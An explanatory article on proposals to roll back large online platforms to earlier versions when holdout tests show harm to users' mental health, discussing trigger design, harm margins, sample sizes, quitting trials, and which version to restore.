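# Rolling back a digital product after evidence of harm to its users as a population

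## What is a product rollback, and who proposed it as a remedy?

A product rollback replaces the current version of a digital product with an earlier one. Software companies routinely do this when an update crashes or loses data. The idea that they should also do it when a product makes its users worse off as a group is much newer. In *Accountability Infrastructure*, a white paper with no legal force, Nathaniel Lubin and Thomas Krendl Gilbert (2023) proposed that large online platforms regularly test their whole product on measures such as mental health, and that the product revert to its last tested version if the results are negative. Lubin had directed the Office of Digital Strategy under President Obama, and Gilbert was a researcher at Cornell Tech who also worked on AI ethics in industry.

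An imaginary video app has ten million users in December, and all of them get the same ranking model (the program that picks the next video), screens and default settings. The full set of components and settings is called a version. In January the company sends out a new ranking model, in February it turns on autoplay, and in March it starts sending more notifications. Each of these changes is a release, which means any change sent to users, whether in code, settings or a model. Every release creates a new version.

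Before turning on autoplay for everyone, the company runs an A/B test, giving the feature to 100,000 randomly chosen users and comparing them with 100,000 others who don't have it. Because users were assigned at random, the company can conclude that autoplay caused any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance. Large platforms run hundreds of experiments every week and rarely publish the results, according to Tech Policy Press' *Experiments are the best kind of transparency*.

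The company can learn little from the autoplay test about the combined effect of all three changes. It also needs a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the December version until the end of March while everyone else gets the new releases. Suppose both groups then answer the same questions about their mood, and the people on the newer version are clearly doing worse. Something in the three releases, or in the way they combine, caused the difference, but the comparison can't show what. A rollback would return all ten million users to an earlier version, such as December's. Turning off only autoplay would be a feature reversal, a smaller step that requires better information about the cause.

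### Acute and structural harm

Lubin and Gilbert wanted whole-product tests because they thought content moderation, the usual way of policing platforms, could not detect the harm that worried them. In content moderation, people or software check individual posts against written rules. This suits what Lubin and Gilbert call acute harm, where one person or system injures another through a discrete act, such as a threat, over a short time. They define structural harm as harm that builds up through exposure to a series of damaging objects or systems and appears in a defined population. Their examples are discrimination, falling trust in institutions and worse mental health. Product-level harm is structural harm that comes from the design or operation of a product as a whole and appears in the outcomes of its users as a group.

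Moderators can delete a threat, but they have nothing to delete when fifteen-year-olds slowly become unhappier on a feed where every video complies with the rules. Lubin and Gilbert describe how this might happen. A feed leads users to compare themselves with others, and some of them come to feel worse. If feeling worse makes them use the app more, as in addiction, a ranking model built to increase viewing time is in effect rewarded, and the loop continues. Lubin and Gilbert propose calculating a second set of measures alongside the engagement figures to act as a circuit breaker on the loop.

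The distinction between the two kinds of harm probably works better as one between two ways of looking at harm, through a single post or through a group's outcomes, than as a way to sort harms into two categories. Lubin and Gilbert class harassment and self-harm content as acute, but a feed that shows such content to the same teenagers for months also exposes them to it over time. Similarly, a count of bullying reports across all users adds up acute acts, but it can still measure what the product does to a population.

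In 2023, Lubin and Gilbert acknowledged that how much structural harm social media caused was still in dispute. They counted this in favor of their approach, which would not require anyone to settle the scientific argument first. A company could pursue growth as it liked until a test showed that a population was worse off.

### Three ways to test a product

The scheme builds on the experiments that companies already run to see whether a change makes people stay longer. The company would also test whether the change makes them worse off, for instance by adding a short survey on depression or on trust in other people. Lubin and Gilbert would require such a test for a new ranking algorithm but not for trivial changes such as a new button color. They describe three testing arrangements, which a company could combine.

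Large launches are the simplest case. A company normally releases a new product or recommender system to a small share of users in a few places, then expands the release if the metrics look good. It would only need to add the harm measures to the metrics it checks during that expansion.

Most changes are small updates that a product team releases in batches, and no single update is likely to have an effect large enough to detect. Teams almost always keep a holdout already, a group of users who don't receive the updates, to measure the updates' combined effect on engagement. Under the proposal, they would also compare the harm measures between the holdout and the users who received the updates, at least once a quarter.

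The third arrangement is a holdout over the full product. The company draws the holdout from its entire user base and judges the product as a whole, without separating its features. Lubin and Gilbert considered this the easiest arrangement to put in place and a natural start for any product without holdouts. If this holdout shows a negative result, they prescribe "a product rollback to the last tested version of the product."

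They propose a rollback only for this arrangement and don't explain why, but the design of the tests suggests a reason. If a company gets a bad result halfway through a launch, it can stop the launch. If one team's batch does badly, the company knows whose work to look at. After a bad result for the full product, it knows only that users of the current version are worse off than people who stayed on the old one, but it can go back to the old version without knowing what caused the harm.

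A rollback is also a blunt response. Lubin and Gilbert did not want to judge every design decision, so they would require only that the product's total effect not get worse over time. This lets a company keep a somewhat harmful feature if other changes make up for it, but when the total does get worse, the rollback removes good releases along with bad ones. Their discussion of TikTok suggests why they might accept that tradeoff. They attribute the app's pull to the combination of its algorithm, its interface and the social conditions around it. If they are right, a search for a single harmful feature could fail even with good data.

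### Who would have to do what

The duties would grow with the number of monthly users. Lubin and Gilbert offered this scale as one option:

| Monthly users | Duty |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Submit a plan for measuring and evaluating possible structural harms |
| 10 million | Collect data on those harms consistently |
| 50 million | Carry out quarterly, enforceable assessments of the product's total effect, with separate results for key subgroups |
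| 100 million | Carry out the same assessments monthly, and also assess specific rollouts in any part of the product with at least 50 million users |

Enforceable assessments begin at 50 million users, so the imaginary video app would have to collect data but would presumably never face a forced rollback. The scale is meant to spare startups, but it would apply well beyond social media. Lubin and Gilbert name the recommendation algorithm of a service like Netflix (but not its shows) and generative AI built into large search engines.

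Lubin and Gilbert divide the administration of their scheme into nine steps, the first four of which come before any test. Step one is to decide which harms take priority, and they thought teenagers' mental health was very likely ready. Step two sets the measures, the size of effect that triggers intervention, and the subgroups the test must cover. Step three sets the minimum number of users, and step four supplies the measuring tools, such as surveys or data from fitness devices. Steps five and six provide evaluators who are independent of the product's developers and rules on what to report. If the result is bad, step seven provides a system for tracking whether the company has done enough to reduce the harm, and step eight a way to escalate if it has not, or if its remedies fail. Step nine is a procedure for revising all of this.

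Lubin and Gilbert believed that companies could run the scheme, or that a government could run it the way it regulates the safety of physical goods. Even in a company-run scheme, they wanted outside evaluators with no financial interest, probably from universities or nonprofits. They had some reason to doubt that a voluntary scheme would work, since by their account many employees who had tried to limit products from the inside later left their companies, not always by choice.

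Lubin and Gilbert also expected most products to pass "quite easily," because the bar for structural harm is so high. That is a guess, since the number that pass depends on the effect size chosen in step two, which they don't specify. The experiments in the white paper are little help here either. In one set, people watched public service messages about COVID-19 in which nurses described emergency rooms and the damage done by people who ignored the rules. The messages made viewers take public health measures more seriously but also lowered their trust in other people. This is decent evidence that content can change a measure of this kind in a controlled setting, at least briefly. Lubin and Gilbert did not intend it as an estimate of any platform's effect, and it has no bearing on whether users recover once a company restores an old version.

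### What the proposal leaves open

Lubin and Gilbert do not define "last tested." In the example, it might mean December's version or, read literally, the March version that just failed. They also do not say how long the rollback would last. December's version might stay in place for a month or until a new version passes a test, and the company might or might not be allowed to bring back autoplay by itself in the meantime.

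They also don't name anyone who may lift the rollback. Steps seven and eight cover a company that does too little, but they give no procedure for a company that has rolled back as required and now wants to release something new. The nearest thing is a passage on Reward Reports, a form of running documentation for AI systems. A full report would log who made a change and why, and what effects would lead the company to reverse or modify it. That would help a company plan how to reverse a particular change, but it doesn't settle when a whole product may move forward again.

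If a company ran the scheme for itself, its managers could settle these things as they came up, but a regulator or court that imposes a rollback on an unwilling company would need them settled in writing beforehand.

### Has anyone adopted it?

No company or regulator seems to have adopted the rule that a whole product should be rolled back if there is evidence that it harms its users as a population, though parts of the idea have spread.

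Companies do reverse features after bad test results. Spotify's *42 percent rolled back* reports a rollback rate of 42% and treats it as a sign that the company's experiments are working. It advises setting "guardrail" measures, which catch unwanted side effects, before an experiment begins, because people who have already seen a result will find ways to explain it away. This is close to what Lubin and Gilbert asked for, but Spotify is reversing features, and it picks the measures itself.

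Lawmakers have opted for disclosure. Minnesota's *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024) took effect on July 1, 2025. The law, as it stands in the *2025 Minnesota Statutes*, requires platforms to publish a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. The required results concern how people engage with certain content, such as posts that users consider low quality or that violate platform policies, so platforms need not report depression scores. A trade association for large technology companies asked a federal court to block the law on free speech grounds, as reported in the Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’*.

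The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million EU users to assess their risks every year, including those to public health and minors, and to undergo an independent audit. In *How to Assess Platform Impact on Mental Health and Civic Norms* (2023), Lubin and Gilbert doubted that these assessments and audits would uncover much structural harm without a requirement to measure such harm. They compared the arrangement to giving researchers the outcomes of a drug trial without telling them who took the drug. The evidence so far supports their doubt. In a 2026 commentary, the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy center, found very little in TikTok's and Meta's 2025 assessments about how large the risks were or whether the countermeasures worked.

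Lubin's later work also emphasizes measurement. In *How Tech Regulation Can Leverage Product Experimentation Results*, Lubin asked for access to companies' experimental results. The court-supervised monitoring plan in *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the full-product holdout but has no rollback step. In *Designing Technology Remedies*, Chapman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed nearly 100 earlier remedies to advise courts in cases such as New Mexico's against Meta. They recommend that social media and AI chatbot companies run holdouts of at least 12 months, whereas the 2023 proposal described timescales of months and quarters. Three members of the team had worked on Lubin's 2025 plan, so their support for the holdout is not really independent. Their list of recommended remedies includes bans on specific unsafe features but not rollback.

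## What counts as a negative result for a whole population?

Lubin and Gilbert leave open how bad a test result must be before a company has to roll back its product. Some threshold is necessary. A company that had to act on any worsening would roll back a harmless product about half the time, because chance would put a few more unhappy people in the group that used it than in the group that didn't.

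The threshold belongs in a trigger, a rule that everyone agrees on before the data come in and that turns test results into a decision. In the imaginary video app, the holdout is still on December's version. The trigger might require a rollback unless the company can show on March 31, with 95% confidence, that the current version has raised the share of users who screen positive for depression by less than 0.5 percentage points. That share is the harm measure, and 0.5 points is the harm margin, the largest worsening the rule allows. The trigger would also list the groups that must pass separately, such as teenagers or the heaviest 1% of users.

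### Choosing the measure and the margin

Lubin and colleagues, who designed the 2025 monitoring plan for courts, expect measures of harm such as depression to respond only weakly to changes in a product. Depression is an obvious candidate because the shortest standard questionnaire has only two questions, but it has many causes outside any app. Experiences such as being bullied in the past week should respond faster, though they reveal less about health. The plan would measure these experiences in the company's own experiments and track long-term health through outside surveys.

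Whether a result looks negative can depend on the measure. Lubin and colleagues recount that Facebook reported that only 0.08% of content views broke its bullying policy, while 11% of 13- to 15-year-olds in a survey said they had been bullied in the previous seven days. Both numbers could be right, because at a rate of 0.08%, a teenager who views 1,000 posts in a week will see about one that breaks the policy. A regulator who saw only the first number might conclude that very little needed fixing.

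The margin is more a moral choice than a statistical one. In an app with ten million users, a margin of 0.5 percentage points allows 50,000 more people to screen positive for depression. The margin can't be zero, because no test of finite size can rule out every possible worsening, but statisticians have no special authority on whether it should be 50,000 people or 5,000. The company has to set the margin before the test, because if it has already seen an increase of 0.4 points, it will tend to justify a margin of 0.5.

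### "No harm detected" and "harm ruled out"

Suppose 10.0% of the holdout screen positive. The table gives four results the company might get for users of the newer version. Each range is a 90% confidence interval, which leaves a 5% chance of error at each end.

| Users in each group | Positive on the newer version | Range for the true change, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10.4% | −0.6 to +1.4 | No harm detected, but harm above the margin is still possible |
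| 62,000 | 10.1% | −0.2 to +0.4 | No harm detected, and harm above the margin ruled out |
| 1,000,000 | 10.2% | +0.1 to +0.3 | Harm detected, but within the margin |
| 62,000 | 10.9% | +0.6 to +1.2 | Harm above the margin detected |

After the first result, the company could truthfully announce that it had found no evidence of harm. But it would have learned very little, because the data are also compatible with an increase of more than a percentage point, or over 100,000 people. Requiring proof of harm before a rollback makes a company better off running small, noisy tests, while requiring it to rule out harm above the margin gives it a reason to run large ones. Medical researchers call a test designed to rule out such harm a noninferiority test, and use it to check that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one.

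A company can pass a noninferiority test by using a measure that hardly ever moves. Careless survey answers also tend to make the two groups look alike. The defense is to choose measures that have moved in earlier experiments. Requiring a rollback after the first result could also be unfair, since the company might lose a quarter's work over a harm that nobody has shown to exist. A regulator could reasonably treat that result as inconclusive and order a larger test with a deadline, requiring a rollback only for the result in the last row of the table or when a company misses the deadline.

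### How many users the test needs

For a harm measure that counts people, the standard approximation for the number of users in each group is

n = 2 × p × (1 − p) × (a + b)² ÷ d²

Here p is the baseline rate, 10%, and d is the margin, 0.005. The number a depends on the risk the company may take of passing a product whose true harm equals the margin. For a 5% risk, a is 1.645, the one-sided value, because only a worsening matters. The number b depends on the test's power, here the chance that a product with no effect passes. For 90% power, b is 1.282. The formula then gives 0.18 × 8.56 ÷ 0.000025, or about 62,000 users in each group.

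The test needs about 62,000 completed questionnaires in each group, a modest number for an app with ten million users. If a fifth of users answer, the company has to ask 310,000 in each group. Halving the margin quadruples the number of users needed. At 90% power, one in ten harmless products will fail the test.

### Averages and heavy users

A random sample of 62,000 users will contain only about 620 people from the 1% who use the product most. If a release raises the rate of positive screens in that group from 10% to 15%, the average for all users rises by 0.05 percentage points. That is a tenth of the margin, so the product would probably pass.

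Requiring the heaviest 1% to pass separately doesn't help if there are only 620 of them in each group. The uncertainty is ten times as large as for the full sample, so the test would fail to rule out a half-point harm about nine times in ten even if the product were harmless. The company needs to oversample these users, which means recruiting a much larger share of them than of everyone else and giving each one less weight in the overall average. But the video app has only 100,000 users in its heaviest 1%, too few to put 62,000 in each group. If the company splits them evenly and a fifth respond, it can reliably rule out only harms of about 1.2 points or more.

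Lubin and Gilbert suggest that platforms could use statistical models to estimate effects on small groups. Such models rely partly on data from similar users, which helps if heavy users react as others do. If heavy users react differently, the model will tend to pull their estimate toward everyone else's and understate the harm.

The concern about heavy users is realistic. *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (Lubin, 2026) cites trial evidence that the most active 1% of New Mexico's teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week on Facebook and Instagram between 2020 and 2024. Lubin, who was an expert witness for the state, compares social media to prescription opioids, which do the most damage to a minority of users. The figures show that use is very uneven, but not how much harm the extra hours cause, because unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use their phones more. A randomized test avoids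 this problem if the company defines heavy users by their behavior before the test. If it uses their behavior during the test, a release that turns light users into heavy ones will change who is in the heavy-user group.

### The 2025 monitoring plan

Lubin and colleagues wrote their plan for a court that has found a social media company liable for harming children, or that is overseeing a settlement. The plan has an internal part, which needs the company's cooperation, and an external part, which doesn't.

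The core of the internal part is the full-product holdout, which the plan calls a universal holdout. It would usually last six or twelve months, to match the company's own review cycles. The company could exempt changes that would be unethical to withhold. It would also have to add harm measures to its ordinary experiments and give outside researchers its experimental results and its teams' goals. The researchers could then see, for example, that a team had launched a feature because it increased viewing time, despite knowing that it made users feel worse.

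In the external part, independent researchers would repeatedly survey large samples of users about their experiences on the company's product and on its competitors'. These surveys could detect whether users of every platform are getting unhappier, which a holdout can't do. Including competitors would provide a rough benchmark for separating the product's influence from that of a pandemic or an election. If enough survey participants also belonged to the holdout, and the company could protect their privacy, the researchers could estimate how product changes affected outcomes the company never measured.

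The plan calls for oversampling the most engaged 1% or even 0.1% of users, as well as groups that earlier research suggests are at greater risk, such as LGBTQ users. The holdout is meant to show that the company's decisions are improving outcomes or "at the very least not making products worse." This is close to a noninferiority test, but the plan doesn't set a harm margin. A court would have to add one before it could use the plan to trigger a rollback.

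Some of the team had a stake in the litigation. Lubin, S. Bryn Austin and Zachary Ward disclosed that they had been retained to advise an attorney general as experts in social media cases, and Amanda Yarnell disclosed research funding from Google. These interests don't make the design worse, but a court should probably find different people to run it. *Meta expert disputes New Mexico testimony on social media mental health causation* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) reported that an economist testifying for Meta objected that Ward's findings on teenagers' mental health were correlations. A universal holdout would meet that objection because it is randomized.

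### Trials of quitting Facebook and Instagram

As far as is publicly known, no platform has published results from a full-product holdout that measured mental health. The best available evidence comes from experiments in which people stop using a product altogether. The largest is reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). Academics and Meta employees collaborated on the study, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

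Researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults in the United States who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. In the fall of 2020, a randomly chosen 27% were offered $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the presidential election. The others got $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterward, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious over the past four weeks.

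Quitting Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041. These effects are small compared with how much people's scores normally vary, which is what a standard deviation measures. The average change was about what would result if 3.8% of people moved up one step on the answer scale, such as from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often." The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after Allcott and colleagues corrected for the many outcomes they had tested.

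The effect of quitting Instagram was largest for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, and the effect of quitting Facebook was larger for people over 35. Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons, so the results are better treated as hypotheses than as findings. They found no significant difference in effect between people who used the platforms more than the median user and people who used them less. This is some evidence that heavy users aren't at special risk, but comparing two halves of a sample reveals little about the heaviest 1% of users.

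These numbers can help in choosing a margin. If scores follow a bell curve and quitting Facebook shifts everyone equally, an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations moves about one percentage point of users out of the worst-off 10%. The half-point margin in the example is therefore about half the estimated effect of Facebook as a whole, and three months of releases will usually have a much smaller effect than that. To rule out a harm of 0.1 percentage points, a company would need about 1.5 million completed questionnaires in each group, which even a very large platform would struggle to collect every quarter. This is a good reason to run holdouts for six or twelve months, so that small harms have time to add up.

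### Why quitting trials can't identify a bad version

A trial of quitting compares a product with whatever people do instead. In the Instagram experiment, participants spent all of the time they gained elsewhere on their phones, mostly on other apps. People who quit Facebook spent about three-quarters of their gained time on other phone use. The results suggest that Facebook in late 2020 was slightly worse for people's mood than the alternatives. They don't show whether it was worse than Facebook in 2019, so they give a company no reason to think an earlier version would be better.

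The results also describe versions of the products that no longer exist. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that researchers can't repeat the 2020 experiments because Facebook and Instagram have changed so much, and that Instagram, for example, switched in 2021 to a feed that relies heavily on algorithms. Newer work has the same problem. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that the researchers said the measure they had tested was "no longer possible" in the United States after Meta ended third-party fact-checking there.

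In 2020, Meta ran its own quitting study, Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from a lawsuit by US school districts. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), internal documents recorded that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely and compared themselves less with others. An earlier version of the story, in The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025), says they left Instagram as well. The districts allege that Meta then stopped the research and blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company. Meta says the method was flawed. In its fuller reply, covered in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), it describes the study as a pilot that tried and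 failed to overcome participants' expectations.

Whatever Meta's reasons for stopping, its objection to the method is reasonable. People who have read that Facebook is bad for them may feel better simply because they have quit. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having the control group quit for a week too, but participants still knew how long they had been away. A holdout reduces it further because most users don't know which version they have. The plaintiffs' account of Mercury is consistent with the published trials but adds little to them without the data. Like those trials, it can't separate the effects of one version from those of another.

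Tests of single features are more useful for that. In Project Daisy, Meta tested hiding the number of likes on posts. In a brief published by the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2025), the school districts quote internal documents in which Meta's researchers found that Daisy significantly reduced how often both teenagers and adults compared their likes with others'. Daisy also cut advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. Meta shelved it and in 2021 offered it as an optional setting, which only 0.72% of users turned on. The plaintiffs chose the quotations, but *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), a discussion paper published by Harvard's Shorenstein Center, also says that likes played a smaller role among teenagers and that revenue and engagement fell.

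### A trial of chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and MIT that looks more like a comparison of versions. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use a text chatbot, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice for four weeks, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that participants received $100 each and that the researchers chose their main questions and outcomes beforehand. The outcomes included loneliness, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

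Fang and colleagues found that voice chatbots at first seemed better than text ones at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to lower dependence. Most alarmingly, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the researchers didn't randomize how long people used it, so lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more.

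The trial was also small for ruling out harm. With about 327 people in each of the three chatbot groups, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, before any gain from adjusting for participants' earlier answers. That is nearly four times the effect of quitting Facebook. A null result from a trial this size wouldn't show that a new voice was safe for millions of people.

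The trigger has to specify when users answer as well as what they are asked. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants felt less lonely right after each daily chatbot session for a week. This doesn't conflict with the four-week trial, which used different chatbots and asked different questions. But a company that measured loneliness only at the end of each session could easily miss an effect that took a month to develop.

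### Looking at the data more than once

Repeated testing makes it more likely that a harmless product will fail at least once. If the product has a one-in-ten chance of failing each test, quarterly tests on fresh samples give it a 34% chance of failing at least once in a year. With the monthly tests that Lubin and Gilbert suggest for the largest platforms, the chance is 72%. Testing several groups separately raises it further.

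The company can reduce the risk of a harmless product failing by testing more users. With about 94,000 users in each group instead of 62,000, each quarterly test would have 97.5% power, and the yearly risk would fall below 10%. A regulator could also require a second test on new users before ordering a rollback. A harmless product would fail both tests only once in a hundred times, but users would stay on a possibly harmful version in the meantime. For severe harms, the trigger could allow an early rollback if an interim result crossed a much stricter threshold.

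Checking the results repeatedly can also favor the company. If its analysts check every day and stop on a day when the results look good, a harmful product gets many chances to pass. Fixing the analysis date in advance solves this, provided that someone outside the company can see when the analysts looked at the results.

### Users who don't answer

Depressed users may be less likely to fill in a questionnaire, and users who have left the app won't see one inside it. This barely distorts the comparison if it happens equally in both groups. But suppose the new version raises the true rate of depression from 10% to 11% and also makes depressed users 10% less likely than others to answer. The measured rate will then be 10.0%, and the survey will miss a harm twice the size of the margin.

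The best way to deal with missing answers is to follow up with everyone in the original groups, including people who have quit, by email or through an outside survey company. The company should also report response rates for each group and recalculate the result under pessimistic assumptions about those who didn't answer. In the deactivation trials, 10% of the Facebook sample and 13% of the Instagram sample didn't complete the final survey, and people in the long deactivation groups were about two percentage points more likely to finish. Allcott and colleagues concluded that this probably hadn't changed the results much.

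They were more worried about who had joined, since less than 1% of the people they invited completed the experiment. A company can avoid most of this selection by assigning users to a holdout without asking for volunteers, although it still has to persuade them to answer the survey. It can check the survey answers against data it already has, such as late-night use.

### When the holdout is not isolated

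Users in a holdout still share the app with everyone else. If the new ranking model promotes videos about people's looks, creators will make more of them, and some will reach the holdout through the old model. Both groups may become unhappier while the difference between them stays close to zero. Statisticians call this interference. It can also occur when a teenager in the holdout feels left out because all their friends have a new messaging feature, which would make the new version look better than it is.

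A company can assign each school or town to a single version so that friends stay together. This takes many more users because people in the same school resemble each other. With 500 users in each school and a correlation of just 0.01 between their answers, the required sample is six times as large, or about 370,000 in each group. This method also works better for messaging than for a video feed that draws on creators all over the world. For a feed, launching the new version in only some countries would isolate the groups better, but the company would have few countries to compare, and they would differ in many other ways.

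The same issue affects what a rollback can achieve. Allcott and colleagues caution that effects might differ if many people left a platform at once. Similarly, returning all ten million users of the video app to December's version would change what creators make and what friends share, so the benefit could be larger or smaller than the difference the company measured in its holdout.

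## Which version is the last tested version?

Suppose the video app sends out one release a week for 39 weeks, starting in January. Version 13 is the product after release 13, and so on. A holdout stays on version 1 the whole time. Every 13 weeks, an outside evaluator compares the holdout with everyone else on the depression screen, using the same harm margin as before, 0.5 percentage points. Version 13 passes in March. In June only 20,000 people in each group answer the survey, and the result for version 26 is inconclusive. In September version 39 fails, with an increase of 0.9 points and a range of 0.6 to 1.2.

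The company now has to roll back, and there are four versions it might return to:

| Possible target | Version | Increase in positive screens over version 1, in points (90% range) | Releases undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release | 38 | Unknown | 1 |
| Last tested version | 26 | +0.4 (−0.1 to +0.9) | 13 |
| Last passing version | 13 | +0.1 (−0.2 to +0.4) | 26 |
| Holdout version | 1 | Zero by definition | 38 |

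In the table, Lubin and Gilbert's phrase "last tested" is taken to mean the most recent version assessed before version 39, since they can't sensibly mean the version that just failed.

### The case for each version

Engineers usually return to the previous release after a crash, because crashes tend to show up within hours of the release that caused them. The timing of a slow harm doesn't identify the release responsible. If one of the 38 releases since version 1 did all the damage, and each is equally suspect, the chance that it was version 39 is only 1 in 38. If it was an earlier release, version 38 is just as bad as version 39. The two-question depression screen also asks about the past two weeks, so some of the answers counted against version 39 describe time people spent on version 38. Going back one release makes sense only if the company has separate evidence against version 39, such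 as a jump in bullying reports on the day it went out.

Version 26 is literally the last tested version, and rolling back to it would preserve half a year of work. But the June survey was too small to show much. If every size of effect seemed equally plausible beforehand, there would be a 37% chance that version 26 is worse than the margin allows. A rule of always choosing the last tested version would also give the company a bad incentive, since any test, however small, would create a more recent version to fall back on. And if a larger retest of version 26 failed in December, the company would have to return to version 39, because that would be the most recent other version with a test result.

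Version 13 is the only one of the four that an evaluator has compared with the baseline and found to be within the margin. Subtracting its result from version 39's suggests that returning to version 13 would lower the rate of positive screens by 0.8 points, with a range of about 0.4 to 1.2. That calculation assumes that the gap between versions 1 and 13 is the same in September as it was in March. Also, when the evaluator ran the March survey, people had used version 13 for about a week, after passing through versions 1 to 12, so nobody knows how six months on version 13 would affect them.

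The evidence for version 1 is more direct. In September, people on version 1 were doing better than people on version 39, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The company also already has version 1 running. But rolling back to it would undo 38 releases, many of them probably harmless or good. If the company has exempted some changes from the holdout because withholding them would be unethical, the rollback target is version 1 plus those changes.

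The last passing version seems the best default. It keeps more of the company's work than the holdout version does, and real evidence supports it. This default also gives the company a reason to run large tests, because every inconclusive result leaves the company with an older version to return to.

### When did the harm begin?

The September result shows that the releases after version 1 have together made users worse off, but not when this happened. The ranges around the three estimates, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, are compatible with very different histories, not only the steady climb the estimates suggest. Perhaps nothing changed until July and one summer release caused all the harm, in which case version 26 is harmless and going back to version 13 wastes a quarter's work. Or perhaps the full 0.9 points had already built up by June, and version 26 is as harmful as version 39.

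The cause could even be older than the pass. Lubin and colleagues note that experiments on platforms typically last weeks at most, while well-being can take six months or more to change. A February release that slowly gets people into the habit of scrolling at night might do little harm by March but a lot by September. Version 13 would then contain the cause, so restoring that version wouldn't help.

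Staggered holdouts would narrow this down. In March the company would freeze a second random group of users on version 13, and in June a third group on version 26. In September the evaluator would survey everyone at once. If about 10% of people screened positive on each of the three old versions and 10.9% did on version 39, the harm would have come from the summer's releases, and version 26 would be a good target. By then the people on version 13 would have used it for six months, so the survey would also pick up much of the delayed harm. The drawback is that, with 62,000 answers from each group and a fifth of users responding, three holdouts would keep 930,000 people, or about 9% of all users, on old versions.

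To find the release that caused the harm, the company could adapt a method programmers use to find bugs. They test the version halfway along, then the middle of whichever half contains the bug, and continue until one release is left. With 38 possible releases, this takes at most six tests. Six tests are quick if each takes minutes, but six quarterly surveys would take a year and a half. Giving several old versions to different random groups at the same time would be quicker. Either method works well only if a single release caused the harm.

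The company's past experiments may also offer clues. If it measures harm in its ordinary experiments, as Lubin and colleagues propose, a July experiment that increased bullying reports would be an obvious place to start. But if all 38 releases contributed equally, each added only about 0.02 points, and a test would need more than 27 million people in each group to detect that. Tests of single releases can also miss harm that appears only when releases are combined.

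### When the first test fails

If version 13 had failed in March, there would have been no last tested version and no last passing version. But a test against a holdout always leaves one version to roll back to, the one the holdout is using. Here that was version 1, and the evaluator would have just found that people on it were doing better, which is enough to make it a sensible target.

Comparing later versions with version 1 doesn't show that version 1 is safe. A noninferiority comparison assumes that the older treatment has good evidence behind it, as *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains, and comparing two unproven therapies usually teaches researchers little. Version 1 is just the product as it was when testing began. If it already made people much more depressed than they would be without the app, later versions could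 pass every test while being just as harmful. The company could check this with a trial in which some people quit the app. It could also test several archived versions at the start and use the best one as its baseline.

A completely new product has no earlier version. Its holdout would have to be people who don't have it yet, and the closest thing to a rollback would be withdrawing the product.

### When something outside the product causes the harm

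Suppose a recession begins in August and raises the rate of positive screens by two points among all users. In September, 12.0% of the holdout and 12.1% of people on version 39 screen positive, so version 39 passes when compared with the holdout. But its rate is two points higher than the 10.1% measured for version 13 in March, and a company that relied on that comparison would roll back its product because of the recession. The trigger should therefore always compare groups surveyed at the same time.

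Sometimes the groups differ a little before a release, especially if the evaluator recruits them through an outside survey. Lubin and colleagues suggest comparing how much each group changes, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If the holdout goes from 10.0% to 12.0% and the other users go from 10.3% to 12.4%, the estimated effect of the release is 2.1 minus 2.0, or 0.1 percentage points.

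It is harder to know what to do when an outside event harms only the people on one version. Release 30 might make it easy to share live video, which does no damage until a war breaks out and people's feeds fill with footage of it. The holdout is less affected because it doesn't have the feature. The harm to users of version 39 required both the feature and the war. A rollback would probably protect people while the war lasted, so it seems right to count this as a failure. But the result is weak evidence about version 39 in quieter times, and the company should be able to ask for a new test later.

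### How a product can get worse while passing every test

The four candidates would mostly be the same version if the company restarted the holdout after every assessment, so that each quarter's product was compared only with the previous quarter's. Lubin and Gilbert similarly suggest that if a company changed its main recommendation algorithm every quarter, a test could combine the quarter's changes and compare the result with the previous version.

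Comparing each version only with the previous one can't stop a product from getting steadily worse if each comparison allows a margin of harm. Suppose the margin is 0.5 percentage points and each quarter's version truly raises the rate of positive screens by 0.4. After eight quarters, the rate has risen by 3.2 points, or 320,000 more people in an app with ten million users, even if every evaluation was correct. If a rollback requires proof of harm above the margin, and 62,000 people in each group answer the survey, the company has about a 90% chance of getting through all eight quarters without a rollback. Larger surveys wouldn't help, because each increase really is within the margin.

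Such a rapid decline is unlikely. A drop of 3.2 points would be about three times Facebook's whole effect in 2020, which was about one percentage point by the rough calculation in the previous section. But a decline of only 0.1 points a quarter would still exceed the margin after six quarters.

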